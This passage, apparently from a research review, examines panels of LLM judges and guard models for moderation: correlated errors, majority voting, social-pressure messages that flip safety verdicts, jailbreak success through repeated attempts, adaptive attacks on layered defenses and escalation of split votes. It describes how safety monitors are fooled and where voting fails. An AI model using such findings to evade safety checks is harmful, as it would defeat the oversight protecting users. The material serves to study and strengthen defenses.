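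Jeon and colleagues used the votes as training labels for small classifiers. To get cleaner labels, they kept only the replies flagged by no judge or by at least five, which removed 45% of the collection. Kappa rose to 0.805, but this was inevitable because the filter selects replies on which the judges agree. Agreement was lowest, at 0.095, for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and then ask the model to combine the answers. The paper doesn't score the majority vote itself, so it doesn't show whether seven judges are better than one.

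Judge models can disagree about harm even when they share instructions. In their audit of 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B label the same replies using the same prompt. One judge supplied the main results and the other served as a check, so the two did not vote.

They agreed almost perfectly on which models refuse harmless requests too often, with a correlation of 0.990 between their estimates and a kappa of 0.847. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated needless refusal rates of 8.61% and 8.71% on one benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.356 for harmful compliance, where their estimates for the same model were 0.11% and 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about replies that gave indirect help or added a disclaimer to risky content.

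The instructions may explain why the two judges agreed more closely on refusals than on harm. They define a refusal by what the reply does, such as declining or evading, which any careful reader can check. They define an unsafe reply as one that helps with toxic, harmful or discriminatory content, but leave the judge to decide what that covers. When judges agree as closely as these two did on refusals, voting can change few verdicts. It could change many more on harm, but there is no agreed answer for the vote to move towards.

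### How often two models are wrong together

Even with an agreed definition, two models can make the same mistake. Researchers have mostly measured this on questions that have an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models pick the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On a set of four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models picked the same wrong option in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure for pairs drawn from 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

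Models from the same company tended to share errors, but on the four-option questions accuracy had a larger effect. Coming from the same company raised the overlap in errors by about two percentage points, while the overlap rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the other set the effects were closer in size, at about seven points for a shared company, eight for a shared architecture and five for accuracy.

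The questions may explain part of the accuracy effect. Strong models answer the easy ones correctly, so their remaining mistakes fall on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. The result also describes only cases where both models are wrong, which happen less often with strong models. A panel of the strongest available models will usually make fewer mistakes than a weaker panel, but the mistakes its members do make will be more alike.

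This measure is no use for harm labels, because two judges that are both wrong about whether a post is harmful must have given the same label. For a yes-or-no decision, the useful figure is how often both are wrong at once. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this for 15 open models that judged whether factual claims were true. Two models that both accept a false claim resemble two guard models that both pass a harmful post.

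They read each model's verdict both from its text output and from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of the false claims with text outputs and 9.1% with probes. The probes did better because each was more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs.

Pairing models from different families helped less than expected. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

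An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims. They jointly accept 13.0% if their error correlation is 0.36, and 11.1% if it is 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate falls to 20%, they jointly accept 9.8%. Here a modest improvement in accuracy reduces joint acceptance more than a clear gain in diversity does, and an operator who accepts a weaker model for variety can end up with more shared errors. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so the company name is a poor guide for choosing a second judge.

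### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli measured shared errors across a whole panel. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

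Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would be with independent judges, who would almost never all give the same wrong label. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%). On 22 of these, the judges split between the two wrong labels, and that disagreement would warn an operator of a possible error. A choice between "safe" and "unsafe" has only one wrong label, so whenever every judge was wrong, the verdict would be unanimous.

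Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided the human labelers. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of labelers agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Attempts to make the judges less alike mostly failed. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.17 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered this to 1.94 votes and accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges by company did not help either. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for other pairs, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Giving extra weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy by 0.2 points.

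Human panels share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this kind of task. The comparison somewhat favors people because the correct answers came from the same crowd.

Repeated votes from one model are usually even more alike than votes from different models. Yang and colleagues ran several judges repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two replies. Repeated votes from Qwen3 models had error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to at most about 1.05 independent votes. MiniMax models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, which made five votes equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.4. Voting barely improved on a single judge. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

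Five different judges from Kohli's panel were worth 1.96 independent votes on average. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an operator gets more from five models than from five runs of one model, and that neither comes close to five independent votes. Yang and colleagues also tested juries of different models, which performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

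### Inputs that every model gets wrong

Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were all wrong on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, and another that used the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. Both predictions were less than half the observed rate, which is the common-mode effect described earlier.

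How often every model in a panel is wrong depends heavily on the form of the question. On 130 graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one of 52 models got the right answer each time. When Chen asked for free-text answers to 79 such questions without the options, every model failed on the same ten (12.7%). With options to choose from, at least one model out of dozens will often pick the right one by luck.

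Harm labels have two options, so the same kind of luck could keep a large panel's all-wrong rate low. This would not help much in practice, because a single lucky vote raises the theoretical ceiling but is overruled by a wrong majority. Neither the 5.2% for mathematics nor the zero for multiple-choice science is a reasonable estimate for a panel of guard models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, which is the ceiling for any method that picks among the models' answers, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong votes concentrated on one option instead of splitting across several options and losing.

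Every model missed five of the questions. In two, the right answer was an option like "both" or "none of the above", which models tend to avoid. Another asked about a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. The rate at which all models are wrong can therefore partly reflect flaws in the test. A harm benchmark with debatable labels would have the same problem, because every judge that disagrees with a bad label counts as wrong.

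### The average member and the best member

Whether a panel looks worthwhile depends on which single model is the baseline. The table compares the panels from Kohli and Manrique and colleagues with two such baselines. The averages come from the members' individual scores.

| Test | Panel | Average member | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), 9 models | 72.0% | 67.5% | 71.8% |
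| Sentence pairs from another source (SNLI), 9 models | 77.7% | not given | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI), 9 models | 88.7% | not given | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench), 9 models | 92.7% | not given | 95.5% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 74.6% | 90.5% |

The two panels whose members' average score is known both beat that average, by 4.5 and almost ten points. Panels beat their best member in one comparison, by 0.2 points, and did worse in four. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, and in most of them a majority vote did worse than the group's best member. On average, the vote was ten points less accurate than the best member on a harder set of questions and two points less accurate on an easier set.

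The main reason is that weaker members outvote the strongest one. On the Colombian law questions, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and lost to the top four. In Kohli's first test, removing one judge from the panel of nine improved its accuracy in six of the nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy the most, by 1.3 points.

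Defenders of panels can answer that an operator who doesn't know which model is best should compare the panel with a typical model. Kohli notes that PoLL, a 2024 method that did much to popularize panels of small models, used the average judge as its baseline, and that the two results don't conflict. Finding the best judge takes labeled examples, and operators with few of them are the most likely to want a panel.

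Kohli's own figures support this reply. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set of sentence pairs but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, which has the same task and labels. An operator who had chosen Claude for its results on the second set would have got 68.3% on the first, 3.7 points less than the panel. Testing on the first set would not have settled the choice either, because Qwen3-32B led the runner-up there by only 1.7 points, about one standard error with 1,000 labeled items. The choice is easier on other tasks. With just 305 questions, Manrique's team established that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate on Colombian law than each of the other 14 models.

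A panel therefore protects the operator against picking a poor judge, but it sacrifices accuracy when the operator could have picked the best one. This protection is more useful where the inputs keep changing, as they do in moderation, because last month's best guard model may not be the best on this month's slang.

The other argument for panels applies to operators who have already decided to pay for several votes. Chen took six models of similar accuracy and compared three votes from different models with three samples from the best one. The mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and its advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across all 60 splits of the data. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated samples. On the mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage shrank to 2.0 points and could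 have been due to chance.

If one guard model is clearly more accurate than the rest, these results favor using it alone. An operator with three guards of similar accuracy would do better to run each once than to run one of them three times.

### Shared errors on harm labels

Most of these measurements come from language and reasoning tasks, such as comparing sentences, solving mathematics problems and answering exam questions. Gorbett and colleagues' true-or-false claims have the same form as a harm label but different content. The studies of harm labels described here measured agreement between judges, which doesn't show whether the judges make the same errors. Seven perfect judges would have a kappa of 1 without making any errors, while a low kappa among seven judges may come from independent mistakes or different definitions.

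A moderation panel could have more or fewer than two effective votes. Guard models trained on the same public datasets would probably share the gaps in those datasets. But guards with different policies will be wrong on different inputs by any one operator's standard. That lowers the correlation between their errors, but only because some of them are applying a policy other than the operator's.

Gorbett and colleagues find some shared errors without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method could catch between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text outputs. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, leaving no contradiction to detect.

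A threatening post has no opposite that must be harmless whenever the post is harmful, so an operator needs human labels to measure how often a whole panel misses harm.

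## Tests with misleading and hostile inputs

Comparing a panel's judgments with human labels measures its errors only on inputs like those in the test set. Voting can correct random errors because they affect different voters at different times, so the other voters can outvote them. It is less effective against inputs written to make a panel fail, because these act on every voter at once.

If five independent voters each have a 40% chance of misjudging a post, the majority misjudges it 32% of the time. If a sentence added to the post raises each voter's chance of error to 90%, the majority is wrong 99% of the time, even though the voters are still independent. When each voter's chance of error is above 50%, the majority is wrong more often than a single voter.

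### Six models and six invented peers

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, showed the same misleading message to all six models in a panel. The models were open, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the panel flagged an item when at least four of them voted to flag it. The items came from six public datasets, 200 from each, and included user prompts, chatbot replies, lines of dialogue and descriptions of everyday actions.

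Each model first judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading six short lines, supposedly from other people who had answered the question. In the wrong-peer condition, all six people chose the wrong label without giving a reason. In the silent-peer condition, all six declined to comment. Hu and Qu wrote these lines themselves, and the models never saw each other's votes.

One harmless item was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged it alone. After six peers had called it unsafe, all six did too, and three rated its harm at 8 out of 10.

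The table gives false-alarm rates on harmless items. The last column shows what the panel's rate would have been if each model had kept its own false-alarm rate but erred independently of the others.

| What the models saw | Average model | Panel | Panel, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six wrong peers | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

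When the models judged alone, voting helped, but the panel still raised 2.5 times as many false alarms as independent voters would have. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.33, so the six votes were equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones. This result directly measures shared errors on harm labels and is close to Kohli's figure for nine judges comparing sentences. But it covers only false alarms, and one of the datasets consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous and their harmful counterparts.

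The models were more likely to judge items harmful when asked again in the presence of silent peers. On three of the datasets, Gemma-2-9B's average harm score for harmless items rose from 0.6 to 7.6 out of 10. The panel then had a higher false-alarm rate (43.0%) than the average model working alone (36.4%). A second round of judging can therefore add more false alarms than voting removes, even if no peer says anything wrong.

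### Why the panel did worse than its members

Correlation between the models isn't needed to explain the 100%, even though all six had read the same message. Hu and Qu took each model's false-alarm rate after the message and calculated how a panel of independent voters with those rates would behave. That panel would also flag essentially every harmless item (last column of the table), because most of its voters would be wrong on nearly every item, leaving too few correct votes to outvote them.

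The average of 87.5% does not show how much the models differed. Six independent voters who each flagged 87.5% of harmless items would produce at least four flags on 97% of them. If five voters flagged every item and the sixth flagged a quarter of them, the average would also be 87.5%, but the panel would flag every item.

Hu and Qu's panel closely resembled this second case. On the three datasets where they compared the two directions of pressure, four models switched to "unsafe" nearly every time they were pushed that way, though one of them had only 24 chances to switch. OLMo-2-7B already labeled every item unsafe when its peers were silent. Only Qwen2.5-32B usually kept its own verdict, and the other five outvoted it.

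The message had an effect even when it wasn't unanimous. With silent peers, Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict to "unsafe" on 6% of the harmless items that it had first called safe. One wrong peer raised this to 29%, and six raised it to 91%. The effect also extended beyond borderline items. Among harmless items that a model had first called safe, 85.7% of those with a harm score of zero flipped after the wrong-peer message, compared with 65.0% of those with a higher score.

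### Pushes toward "unsafe" and toward "safe"

Models changed their silent-peer verdicts 75.3% of the time when disagreeing peers pushed toward "unsafe", but only 16.8% of the time when the peers pushed toward "safe". The size of the gap is approximate because the two figures come from different mixes of items and models.

This asymmetry helped the panel catch harmful items. Peers that gave wrong answers raised the average model's miss rate from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's miss rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Voting worked here because most of the models resisted pushes toward "safe". Qwen2.5-7B followed 95.6% of them, so a panel of similar models would have missed many more harmful items.

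Hu and Qu produced a stronger effect in this direction by telling the models that a senior reviewer had examined a harmful item and found it safe. This message overturned 99.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's previously correct verdicts, 75.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's, about a third each of Gemma-2-9B's and Qwen2.5-32B's, and none of the other two models'.

The paper doesn't report how the panel voted after this message, but these rates allow a rough estimate. The panel passes an item if at least three of its six models vote "safe". If the models switched their votes independently at these rates, the panel would pass about 44% of the harmful items that all six had flagged when judging alone. The small rise in misses after the peer message therefore doesn't establish that panels in general resist pressure to call harmful content safe.

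### What the small models and artificial messages leave open

Hu and Qu also tried the wrong-peer message on four OpenAI models, with at most 40 harmless items per dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every verdict it had first got right. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4o-mini changed 78% to 95% of its initially correct verdicts, GPT-4.1-mini changed 8% to 20%, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini changed 12% to 58%. Newer models were not reliably more resistant, and the test included none of the largest models of 2026.

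The messages were also unlike a real discussion, in which panel members would often be right, disagree with each other and give reasons. The wrong peers always agreed on the wrong label. The experiment can't separate the effect of that label from the effect of the names and phrasing around it.

A panel can avoid this failure by collecting every vote before any member sees what the others think. Warnings were less effective. When Hu and Qu told Qwen2.5-7B to think independently, it restored 44% of the verdicts that the messages had changed. But separate voting doesn't help if the misleading text is in the post or reply being judged, because every voter has to read it.

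### Judges that read attacked outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested judges on text that models had produced under attack. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and used five methods, including plain repeated asking, to get four open models to comply. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people then labeled 6,642 that it had called harmful. The human labelers agreed with it on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round.)

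Four other judges, including Meta's LlamaGuard-3, then labeled 2,746 of these outputs, chosen so that half were harmful according to the human labels. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

A different threshold would not have fixed this. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that one judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

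Majority voting adds little accuracy when judges are this weak. If five independent voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 59% of the time, and with 101 such voters it is right only about 84% of the time. These judges were also far from independent. When the other three judges were all wrong about an output, the remaining judge did much worse than usual, and in one case was right only 17% of the time, whereas its accuracy would not have changed if the judges' errors were independent.

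The judges' average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either. On some requests, almost all the judges chose the wrong label, so an operator who took their agreement as a sign of certainty would have been confident in that label.

These figures don't measure a guard's accuracy on ordinary traffic. The screening removed most plain refusals, which are easy to label, and any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed. The human labelers also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, so a judge that requires usable instructions would lose points for applying a different definition.

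### Voting against retrying

Retrying gives an attacker more chances to find a model's occasional mistakes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, neither a phrase matcher nor a judge based on Qwen3 counted any successes. With 100 replies per request at a temperature of 0.8, the phrase matcher counted a success on every request, and the Qwen3 judge counted one on half of them.

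The 50% may still be too high. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and a judge that wrongly marked just 0.7% of harmless replies as harmful would find at least one "success" among 100 replies about half the time, even if the model never complied. The same problem affects the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that generate many outputs and keep one that a judge calls harmful, because the output they keep may be a false alarm.

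Larger tests confirm that repeated attempts can get past a model's refusals. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), attackers sent up to 7,200 random variations of each request and succeeded on 98% of requests to Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on 14% with a version retrained to refuse more robustly. With a version retrained by another method, they succeeded on 17.3% of requests within 1,200 attempts and 22.0% within 7,200. This slow rise fits the pattern in which a few requests succeed easily and most almost never do.

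Feng and colleagues use that pattern to predict the results of large attacks from smaller ones. If a share S of requests has resisted n attempts, the share that will resist N attempts is approximately

S · (n/N)ᵃ,

where a is the parameter they fit to the spread of success probabilities. If 40% of requests have resisted 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 16% should resist 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that an attack's success on the first attempt doesn't determine how it ranks later. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started behind another but was ahead by the 15th attempt.

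Whether randomness helps the defender or the attacker depends on how often the model complies with the request. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, voting on every attempt removed most of the attacker's chance successes but not the mistakes the model usually makes.

Making the model always give the same reply to the same prompt also removes lucky draws, and it needs no extra votes. Neither this nor voting stops an attacker who rewords the request until some version works reliably. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that many jailbreaks no longer count as successes when a judge must call them harmful ten times in a row, but that attackers can recover the lost successes by selecting prompts for consistency.

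None of these studies ran repeated attempts against a voting defense, so any estimate of how much voting helps is calculated rather than measured.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defense or feedback from it. Researchers learned from image classifiers that combining defenses may not stop such an attack. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke three defenses that each combined several weaker ones. One of these used three separate detectors, and fooling all of them took barely more image distortion than fooling the strongest one alone. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, similarly broke 12 defenses for language models, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

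*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) describes a combined defense that held up better, though with limits. The defense makes two changes to the input and adds a check on the output. "Spotlighting" marks the user's message as data that the model should not obey as instructions, and a "self-reminder" restates the model's safety duties. The same model then rereads only its own reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. The system refuses if either the model declines to answer or the check flags the reply, much like the one-flag rule.

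One study compared the success rate of 300 harmful requests, each sent once in a fixed form, with that of an attacking model that could revise its prompts over ten attempts.

| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
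| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attacks had the lowest success rate against the layered defense in every column, although its lead over the self-reminder on Llama after ten attempts could be due to chance. Spotlighting did about twice as badly as the self-reminder on Llama once the attacker could retry, which the fixed test results did not suggest.

On Qwen, most of the increase in failures came from the attacker retrying rather than learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 requests, the layered defense failed on 11 in the fixed test, on 41 when the attacker had ten attempts but couldn't see the replies, and on 48 when the attacker could see them. The difference between 41 and 48 was not statistically significant.

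The output check accounted for most of the advantage over a single input defense. With both input changes but no check, the fixed attacks on Qwen succeeded 18.3% of the time, two percentage points less than with spotlighting alone. Adding the check lowered this to 9.7%. The check reads the reply without the attacker's message, so arguments in that message can't influence it directly.

Bayoumi and colleagues say a second input defense adds little because the two defenses fail on largely the same requests. Of the requests that got past spotlighting on Qwen after ten attempts, 73% also got past the self-reminder, but so did 60.3% of all requests. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the two defenses' failures, similar to the correlation between Hu and Qu's models when they judged alone.

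An earlier version of the defense was a cascade in which a classifier selected the prompts that needed the input changes. The classifier labeled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and applied the defense to every request.

The protection also caused more false alarms. On harmless prompts written to look dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. The output check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 wrong refusals and 4 of Llama's 64, so using the check with lighter input changes might be a better tradeoff.

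The success rates are uncertain. A stronger attacker with more than ten attempts would probably succeed more often. But some of the recorded successes may be false alarms, because the attack stopped as soon as a HarmBench classifier labeled a reply harmful, and a related HarmBench classifier was among the judges that did little better than chance in the ICML audit.

### Whether anyone has attacked a vote

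Smoothing, unlike the layered defense, takes a majority vote, and researchers have run some adaptive tests on it. In 2023, Robey and colleagues attacked an approximation of SmoothLLM, then tried the resulting prompts on SmoothLLM itself. Those prompts were no more effective than ones prepared against an undefended model.

Lin and colleagues later aimed PAIR, an automated attack that revises its prompts, directly at several smoothing defenses. On Vicuna, this raised PAIR's success rate from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM, and from 20% to 22% against their own disrupt-and-rectify method with the learned choice of rewrite. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 34% to 40% against SmoothLLM and from 12% to 16% against disrupt-and-rectify.

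These increases are modest, but the tests were limited. Lin and colleagues used a single attack method and included their own defense in the comparison. Robey and colleagues also tested their own method. Nasr and colleagues later broke many defenses with reported attack success rates near zero, so a small rise under one automated attack is weak evidence that voting resists a determined attacker.

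There is even less evidence for panels of different models. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that mixed panels of judges were much harder to manipulate than single judges, and that larger panels did better. But those judges mostly compared or scored answers instead of labeling harm, and the attacks appear to have targeted one model rather than the panel's combined vote.

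No published study appears to have tested a panel of guard models against an attacker who receives feedback from the panel's vote. Such an attacker would only need to find a text that misleads most of the panel.

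## Experiments that use disagreement to decide what to escalate

A three-to-two vote produces a decision, but the split suggests that the decision may be wrong. An operator can send such an input to a human reviewer or a stronger model instead of following the majority. Escalating split votes can help even where voting barely improves accuracy, because a model's votes may split on an input whether or not the majority is right.

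### Coverage and the cost of a review

In selective prediction, a system decides some inputs automatically and escalates the rest. Researchers report its coverage, which is the share of inputs it decides, together with its error rate on those inputs. The error rate means little alone, since a system can make almost no errors by escalating nearly everything.

Suppose three guard models vote on 10,000 posts, 500 of them harmful. The numbers are invented.

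| Guards that flag the post | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 9,000 |
| One | 40 | 300 |
| Two | 60 | 120 |
| All three | 350 | 80 |

This example assigns a loss of 5 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review, and assumes that reviewers are always right. A majority vote produces 90 misses and 200 false alarms, for a total loss of 650. Escalating the 520 posts with split votes lowers coverage to 94.8%. The reviews add a loss of 260, and the remaining 50 misses and 80 false alarms add 330, so the total falls to 590. If the loss per review were 0.7, the total would be 694, and the operator would do better without reviews.

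The same costs determine the best action for a single post. If the post is harmful with probability p, passing it costs 5p on average, removing it costs 1 − p, and reviewing it costs 0.5. Reviewing has the lowest average cost when p is between 10% and 50%, which includes posts with one flag (12% harmful) and two flags (33% harmful). A post that is 60% likely to be harmful is also uncertain, but removing it costs less on average than reviewing it.

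### Answering only when three runs agree

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared voting with filtering on the same runs. The task was question answering rather than moderation. Each AI agent used search tools to answer 200 questions that required combining facts from several encyclopedia passages, and attempted each question ten times. Mehta then simulated votes of three runs.

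| Model | One run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added between 0 and 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini. Mehta argues that voting helped little because an early wrong step, such as a bad first search, commits an agent to a wrong answer, and on some questions the agent makes the same mistake in nearly every run.

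The two gains are hard to compare because the voting system answered every question, while the filter skipped about four in ten or more. The table implies that for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, the majority answer would have been right on 62% to 73% of the skipped questions. Most of the withheld answers were therefore correct, and withholding them makes sense only if preventing errors matters much more than saving reviewers' time.

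With Gemini, the majority answer was right on 73% of the questions where all ten runs agreed and about 70% of the others, so agreement on the final answer barely predicted whether it was right. The number of different action sequences was a better predictor. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time when its ten runs followed at most two different sequences, and 41.2% of the time when they followed four or more. An operator would have to check which kind of disagreement predicts errors for the model in use.

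Agreement is probably weaker evidence of correctness for harm labels than for these questions, because with only two labels, three random guesses would all match a quarter of the time.

### Escalation from a single run

A guard model's label comes with a probability, so an operator can also escalate the least confident labels without repeated runs. In Hu's tests, this lowered the error rate on the remaining decisions for every model, but by very different amounts. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate for Gemma-2-9B was 8%, compared with 17% when it decided every item. OLMo-2-7B, which missed half of the harmful items, still averaged 25%, compared with 32%. Correcting the models' overconfidence with a single scaling factor did not change how their decisions ranked by confidence, so an operator who reviews a fixed share would still review the same items.

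In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict whether a moderation decision is correct. Its inputs are the probabilities of the possible answers, the moderating model's stated confidence, and two extra answers that model can give, one for inconclusive evidence and one for cases the policy doesn't cover. The system can send the inconclusive cases to senior reviewers and use the uncovered cases to improve the guidelines. The researchers avoided repeated sampling because of its cost at production scale.

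The paper tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on about 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong. The learned rule escalated 148 decisions, while the best rule based on a single confidence signal escalated 331. The paper reports costs of $38 for the learned rule, $132 for the single-signal rule and $127 for trusting every decision.

These savings are much too large because the cost formula counts each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the total, then subtracts its cost again. A review costs about 64% as much as an undetected error in this study, so 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors. The published accuracy scores imply that the reviews caught about 105, a net saving of only about ten errors out of 150. The single-signal rule must have lost money, since its 331 reviews cost as much as 212 errors. On a test of short videos, even the learned rule lost money with GPT-4o-mini. It escalated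 80 decisions, which cost as much as 51 errors, but the test contained only 45 errors.

The learned rule chose better cases to escalate than a confidence threshold did. But escalation saves money only if the share of escalated decisions that are wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. At a ratio of 0.64, more than 64% of the escalated decisions have to be wrong.

### Posts that divide people

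Another reason some operators escalate is that they want people to decide the cases on which reasonable people differ. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to find such cases using agents' reasons as well as their votes. They ran GPT-5.4-Nano with five sets of instructions, which emphasized preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each resulting agent voted to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The researchers then measured how similar the justifications were in meaning, and counted the votes as agreeing if at least four of the five were the same.

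This sorts comments into four states. The table shows how 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection fell across those states, and how much human annotators disagreed about them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' votes | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 |
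| Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most where the agents gave similar reasons but voted differently. One such comment accused an unnamed group of losing touch with reality and destroying "everything we built". The agents identified the same features, but those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the comment, while those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. Missing context could also explain the split, since the comment doesn't name the group.

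The four-state method had an F1 score of 0.59 at finding the quarter of comments that divided annotators most. A measure of how evenly the five votes split scored 0.50, and agreement among ten samples from one agent scored 0.49. The four-state method also scored 0.50 when all five agents had identical instructions, so the gain came from giving the agents different viewpoints, not from taking more samples.

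The agents voted differently on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so escalating every disagreement would limit coverage to 24%. Escalating only the 127 comments where agents gave similar reasons but voted differently would raise coverage to 87%, but would include at most about half of the 250 comments that divided people most.

Human disagreement also doesn't show which automatic decisions are harmful. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) examined 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection that records what share of human raters called each comment toxic. A cheap commercial model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment with probabilities, including whether it was toxic overall and whether it contained a threat or an insult.

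Yadav compared two signals for escalation: how close the overall probability was to 50%, and the model's average uncertainty about six specific kinds of toxicity. The middle column below gives the probability that a signal ranks a comment that strongly divided people above one that didn't. The last column gives a penalty score averaged over all levels of coverage, where lower is better.

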